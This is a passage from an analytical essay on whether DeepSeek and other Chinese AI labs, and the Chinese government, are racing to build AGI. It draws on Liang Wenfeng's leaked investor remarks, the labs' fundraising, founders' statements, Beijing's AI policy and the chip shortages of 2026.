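Liang had not considered money a difficulty in 2024, but it had become a limit as well. He now said that DeepSeek could not train a model as large as the biggest ones even if it spent the whole 50 billion yuan.

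After DeepSeek raised money, it wanted to buy chips quickly, and by October 2026 it was reportedly building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. This suggests that a shortage of chips had been holding it back, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek is racing. A lab pursuing AGI at its own pace would also buy more chips if it could, and so would one with a growing number of customers.

Work that needs few chips is better evidence of whether DeepSeek is racing. Liang considers continual learning the next big breakthrough, and he told investors that exploring it takes ideas and hardly any compute. He could have put a large team on it full time without extra chips. Instead he compared the search to a lucky dip in which anybody at the company can try, and said there was nothing to allocate. He may believe that discoveries can't be forced. Even so, the chip shortage doesn't explain why DeepSeek looks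 unhurried on the problem he regards as the key to AGI.

The shortage also can't explain why he was relaxed about sharing the market. DeepSeek may want to move faster than the shortage allows, but so far there is little sign that it feels it must beat a rival.

### Does the business pay for AGI or replace it?

By 2026 DeepSeek had more of a business than Liang had described in 2023. He expected business customers to bring in a few hundred million dollars that year and thought about a billion dollars a year would cover the company's costs. DeepSeek was also preparing to list on the Shanghai stock exchange in 2027, according to 林.

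When an investor asked Liang how he would balance AGI research against the capital markets, he replied "we want it all" (The Low Down's translation). He said DeepSeek differs from Bell Labs, the telephone company AT&T's research laboratory, because DeepSeek has to earn its own money. He also said that if technical progress stopped, selling API access would be enough to support a listed company.

Sceptics could see this as the start of a familiar shift from research to products. Liang answered that DeepSeek had always been commercialising but had never made it the goal, and that a full turn to business was very far off. He said a few people could run the API without sales or customer service staff.

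Liang considered a coding agent the most important thing to build at this stage, ahead of agents for finance or medicine. Customers pay for coding agents, and DeepSeek's researchers can use them to write the software for its next model. As long as the best-selling product also speeds up the research, we can infer little from business success about whether the goal has changed.

DeepSeek can't yet fund its work toward AGI from revenue. Its revenue of a few hundred million dollars is small compared with the roughly $7.4 billion it raised in June, so investors, including Liang, are paying for most of the work. They may become less patient after a stock market listing, when shareholders will expect regular results. If DeepSeek then moved into video generation or built a large sales force, that would be a sign that it no longer put AGI first.

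### From the leak to December 2026

In late July, Bloomberg reported that Liang had told prospective investors to hold off on a second funding round. Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*, relayed the report and wrote that Liang was frustrated that his remarks about Nvidia and the gap with the United States had become public. A DeepSeek insider told Sina Tech that talk of a pause was "not credible".

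If there was a pause, it was short. In October the Shanghai Securities News reported that DeepSeek was seeking up to 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) for computing infrastructure, model training and hiring, with Tencent and CATL among the largest prospective investors. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) repeated the figure, which came from one unnamed source, and DeepSeek did not comment. Two days later, EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Financing Reaches 100 Billion Yuan After Fundraising Goal Rises* (2026) described the round as closed. The two outlets give different original targets, 50 billion and 80 billion yuan. The evidence for this round is weaker than for the first.

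If the reports are right, DeepSeek raised about 150 billion yuan, or $22 billion, within five months. That is a large commitment for a company that had never taken outside money, but an investor at the May meeting had said each global leader's spending was on the scale of $100 billion.

In November, DeepSeek engineer Gao Xi spoke at a conference in Wuzhen. DeepSeek had just published the software that runs its models for customers, and he said the purpose was to help AGI arrive sooner. "When AGI arrives, you won't care which firm develops it," he said, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster*. He said the opponent in AI competition is time, not other developers. Gao wanted AGI soon and did not mind who built it. This is almost the reverse of ChinaTalk's impression of Liang, but it doesn't describe a race for AGI either. Gao was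 speaking at a public event, where a Chinese company has good reason to sound cooperative.

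## How representative is DeepSeek of Chinese labs and of the Chinese government?

DeepSeek could put AGI first for three years because Liang's hedge fund funded it. Other Chinese startups had to satisfy outside investors. Zhipu took money from Alibaba and Tencent, and Moonshot took $1 billion from Alibaba. In its 2024 interview with Liang, as translated by ChinaTalk, Waves said DeepSeek was the only one of seven leading large-model startups without consumer applications, and the only one that had not fully considered how to make money.

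Liang also thought DeepSeek was unusual. He said in that interview that most Chinese companies were used to following, not innovating. Waves said they followed because many people believed that Americans were better at inventing and the Chinese at applying inventions, and because following was cheaper when a new generation of models would appear within months anyway.

Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to lead AI research at Tencent, described similar caution in January 2026 at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he said people in China still preferred safer problems. He said they could reproduce a proven method within months, but did not know how to approach continual learning or whether anyone could make it work. Liang considers continual learning the next step towards AGI.

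If DeepSeek is an exception, we can learn little about other labs from Liang's interviews. But DeepSeek has become somewhat more like other labs since 2024, because it now has outside investors and expects substantial revenue.

### What the other founders say

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, told staff in a July 2026 memo that the company would put AGI ahead of short-term commercialisation. "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*. In an earlier remark, which ChinaTalk quoted in April 2025, Tang said that Zhipu needed to plan for AGI with an "aim to lead the world", which is more competitive than anything in Liang's two interviews.

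Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said in a podcast that the founders' original goal was to explore what AGI is, not simply to make money (Chan quoted the Chinese text in February 2026). But Tang announced a change of strategy in the memo, which suggests that commercial work had taken priority for a while.

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has said he named the company after a "moonshot" mission to reach AGI. By April 2025 he had called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. At AGI-Next he quoted a conversation with Moonshot's model, Kimi, to the effect that abandoning AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation. He was under little pressure to sell shares quickly. Caixin's *Moonshot AI Rules Out Quick IPO After Raising $500 Million* (2026) reports that he told staff in a letter dated 31 December 2025 that Moonshot had just raised $500 million and held more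 than 10 billion yuan in cash.

By April 2025, Yan Junjie of MiniMax had compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Red Army's year-long retreat in the 1930s. In a July 2026 memo, which a MiniMax executive posted in full on X, he promised staff that he would take no salary until the company achieved AGI. The Next Web's *MiniMax's CEO won't take a salary until AGI* pointed out that a founder's wealth is in shares, so giving up a salary costs him little. Yan also promised to give away shares worth 5 per cent of the company, mostly to staff, which does cost him. But MiniMax's shares had lost about 80 per cent of their value since March, and on the same day the company set out to raise up to $2 billion, so he had strong reasons to reassure employees whatever he believed about AGI.

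Alibaba is a different kind of company because it earns most of its money from online shopping and cloud computing. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in early 2025 that its "ultimate goal is to achieve AGI", and he gave a commercial reason. He argued that wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so AI that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. In a speech that autumn, he called AGI a certainty and said AI would then surpass human intelligence and improve itself. In September 2026, he said that machine thinking could one day be 1,000 times greater than human thinking, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026). Such forecasts also help Alibaba sell computing power, but Wu has repeated the goal for more than a year and a half.

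Tencent's Yao wants to build AGI too, according to a June 2026 news story reposted in Awesome Capital's *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026). He leads research at Tencent but does not run the company.

The evidence that DeepSeek is not representative is older. Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, had said by April 2025 that the most powerful AI was "far from AGI" and that nobody knew how to reach it. He had earlier predicted that AGI would not arrive before 2034. Both remarks are about timing, and a company can pursue AGI even if its leader considers it distant. 01.AI is a clearer counterexample because it retreated from foundation models, as ChinaTalk also reported in April 2025.

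So DeepSeek is unusual in how it paid for its research and how little it cared about products, but its stated goal is common among China's leading model developers. It is less certain that this goal steers the other labs' research. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Graylin found that Chinese labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. That definition is close to OpenAI's, so the labs differ from OpenAI mainly in how much importance they give to reaching AGI.

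Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at AGI-Next that American companies put a huge share of their compute into next-generation research, while his own team used most of its compute to meet delivery requirements. So whatever Wu said about AGI, Alibaba put customers ahead of next-generation research when it allocated chips.

### Does DeepSeek still lead?

Liang's words attract attention partly because DeepSeek is China's best-known lab, but it may no longer have the best model. In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The previous largest open model was DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion (Willison, 2026). Interconnects' *Kimi K3* described K3 as the strongest open model and Moonshot as competing with OpenAI and Anthropic with "far, far fewer resources".

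In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* ranked its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, first among models with downloadable weights. He calculated from benchmark scores that it was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Liang had told investors in May that he hoped to cut DeepSeek's gap to six or even three months, so by this measure Moonshot reached his target before DeepSeek did.

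The change does little to support the sceptics, because Yang also says Moonshot exists to reach AGI. If anything, the case that leading Chinese labs are aiming for AGI now depends less on Liang.

### What Beijing means by 通用人工智能

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and 通用 means "general-purpose" or "universal". The term can mean either AGI or what English separately calls "general-purpose AI", software that can do many kinds of task.

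In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's highest bodies, called for the development of 通用人工智能 and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. According to the Skeptic, a character ChinaTalk invented, China's top leaders had never used the term before. A 2017 government AI plan had mentioned it once, in a phrase about mathematical models.

Party media in China often explain such announcements afterwards. A few months later, an article in the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, contrasted 通用人工智能 with specialised AI, which uses a fixed set of algorithms for a particular task. Chan and the Skeptic both conclude that the Politburo meant general-purpose AI, but the passage Chan translates is more ambiguous. It also calls the technology "strong AI", a common name for AI with humanlike intelligence, and describes it as able to generalise as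 people do and solve new problems creatively. However, its example, a system that combines text, images and speech, could be an ordinary chatbot today. The article therefore doesn't settle which meaning the Politburo had in mind, though nothing in it suggests AI that surpasses people or transforms society.

Later policy is easier to interpret. The AI Plus programme, which the government launched in August 2025, aims for 70 per cent adoption of AI agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy*. Its priorities include manufacturing, healthcare and finance. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told a panel at Davos that the document does not mention AGI or chips. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* reported that the panellists broadly agreed China was not treating AI as a race centred on AGI. One of them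 was Zhang Yutong, the president of Moonshot, whose founder says the company's mission is AGI. The two positions are compatible if she was describing national policy.

The Wire China reported that the government also plans to increase the supply of compute and data to companies of all sizes. That could help AGI research, but the purpose is to spread AI through the economy.

Chan argued in February 2026 that a government racing to AGI would want to keep its best models closed, whereas Beijing was promoting open ones. That July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. Lab leaders told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to close their weights. Such controls would weaken Chan's argument, although Beijing might impose them for commercial or security reasons that have little to do with AGI.

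### The case that the state pursues both

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) agrees that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society, but argues that the country has "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". CSET says China is investing in several routes to AGI: large models such as DeepSeek's, AI modelled on the brain, hybrid systems that use brain-computer interfaces, and embodied AI.

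CSET reports that several leading Chinese scientists consider embodied AI the most likely route to an early form of AGI, because a machine that acts in the physical world gets limitless data and can keep learning from it. If they are right, putting AI into factories and cities could advance AGI research, and the sceptics' distinction between applications and AGI would no longer fully hold. Liang's roadmap reverses this order and puts robots last.

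Some state institutions have AGI as their declared purpose. Chan lists the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which looks for brain-inspired routes to AGI, and similar institutes in Chongqing and Hefei. So it is too strong to say that no part of the Chinese state aims at AGI.

But we can infer little about the scale or speed of the work from the existence of these institutes. In one funding round, the industry ministry listed 通用人工智能 alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, and the projects planned data centres with 1,024 GPUs. High-Flyer had bought about ten times as many in 2021. CSET makes a good case that the state supports AGI research, but it does not show that Beijing is hurrying to develop AGI first.

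### Liang's meetings and the state's stake in DeepSeek

Liang attended a symposium with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek's success sent technology stocks down. According to the state broadcaster's account, relayed by Geopolitechs, Li was asking people in education, science, culture, health and sport, as well as business, for their opinions on the draft of the government's annual work report. A year later, MiniMax founder Yan Junjie became the second founder of a foundation-model company to attend one, according to Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China's Premier*.

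The invitations show that officials value these companies and want to hear from them, but not that officials share the founders' goal. Nobody has published what Liang told Li about AGI, if he raised it at all. At Liang's later meeting with Xi, hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD had the most prestigious seats. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that China's leaders seemed surprised by their developers' success, which suggests that DeepSeek wasn't carrying out a state plan for AGI. The leaders responded by encouraging local governments to put AI to use faster.

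In May 2026 Liang told investors that "the government won't give me a single cent", according to The Low Down's translation of the leaked transcript. A month later a state fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, bought a stake in DeepSeek. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) put the fund's contribution at 1 billion yuan, about 2 per cent of the money raised. At a valuation of 400 billion yuan, that would buy 0.25 per cent of the company.

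The two reports are compatible. Liang was explaining why DeepSeek had to earn money, and the fund's money was not a subsidy, because an investor who buys shares expects a return. The fund also bought its shares after he spoke.

The state may have more influence than the size of its stake suggests. The Information reported that every outside investor except the state fund had to accept a five-year lock-up and no voting rights. Reuters could not verify this, according to Emirates 24/7's *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*. Graylin calls DeepSeek "partially state-owned" and thinks its valuation partly reflects an expectation of long-term state support. But the state's role was smaller than some had expected. Jiang and Chen's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* mentions earlier speculation that the larger state fund that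 finances China's chip industry would lead the round instead of Liang.

### Investment, chips and belief

ChinaTalk's Skeptic relied heavily on the gap between Chinese and American spending, using figures from early 2025. Spending in both countries has since risen sharply. The table compares the older capital spending figures with Alibaba's latest results, as summarised in AlphaSense's *Alibaba Group Holding Ltd Earnings*, and with the American companies' plans, which Fortune reported in October 2026 in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*.

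| Company | ChinaTalk's figures from early 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | $17.5 billion a year, planned | about $17.6 billion from April to September |
| Amazon | $77.8 billion in 2024 | about $220 billion, planned |
| Microsoft | $75.6 billion in 2024 | about $170 billion, planned |
| Google (Alphabet in 2026) | $52.6 billion in 2024 | up to $205 billion, planned |

Alibaba now spends in six months what the Skeptic expected it to spend in a year, but it has fallen further behind Amazon. In early 2025 it planned to spend between a fifth and a quarter as much as Amazon, and it now spends about a sixth as much. These totals are only a rough guide to AI spending, since Amazon's also includes warehouses.

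The Skeptic's argument that Chinese investors would not pay for AGI research is much weaker now. Excluding DeepSeek, no major Chinese AI startup was valued above $3.3 billion in early 2025. Zhipu raised $4 billion in one week of July 2026. Investors may be betting on revenue rather than AGI, but the labs can raise money.

Chips are now harder to get. Wu said in May 2026 that Alibaba would probably spend "far, far" more than it had planned, although it had just recorded its first operating loss since 2021, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba, Tencent Investors Look Past Slow Growth to AI Potential* (2026). By November, Alibaba was warning that it might lower its 20-gigawatt target for computing capacity. Sean (2026), in *Alibaba Cloud*, linked the possible cut to the wait for the company's own chips. Alibaba has unmet demand and is willing to lose money, so it would be unlikely to consider such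 a cut if it could buy all the chips it wanted. But much of that demand comes from carmakers, state enterprises and other cloud customers, so Alibaba's spending is not a reliable measure of its belief in AGI either.

The labs describe the same shortage of compute. Lin estimated in January 2026 that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much. Chinese practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and that labs still trained their best models largely on Nvidia hardware in data centres abroad. Trivium China, in *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026), took Liang's remarks to investors as further evidence that a lack of compute is what holds Chinese labs back.

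A lack of chips explains the companies' low spending in 2026 better than a lack of belief in AGI does. Yao's complaint about safe problems suggests that more chips alone would not lead Chinese labs to pursue riskier research, but that concerns how they use compute rather than how much they buy.

The chip shortage explains less of the government's behaviour. Beijing could have concentrated the chips China already has, or rushed to import as many Nvidia H200 chips as possible. In February 2026 Chan found no sign that the government was taking over companies' data centres, and saw it balancing chip imports against the interests of China's own chipmakers. A government that expected AGI soon and thought arriving second would be disastrous would probably have chosen differently.
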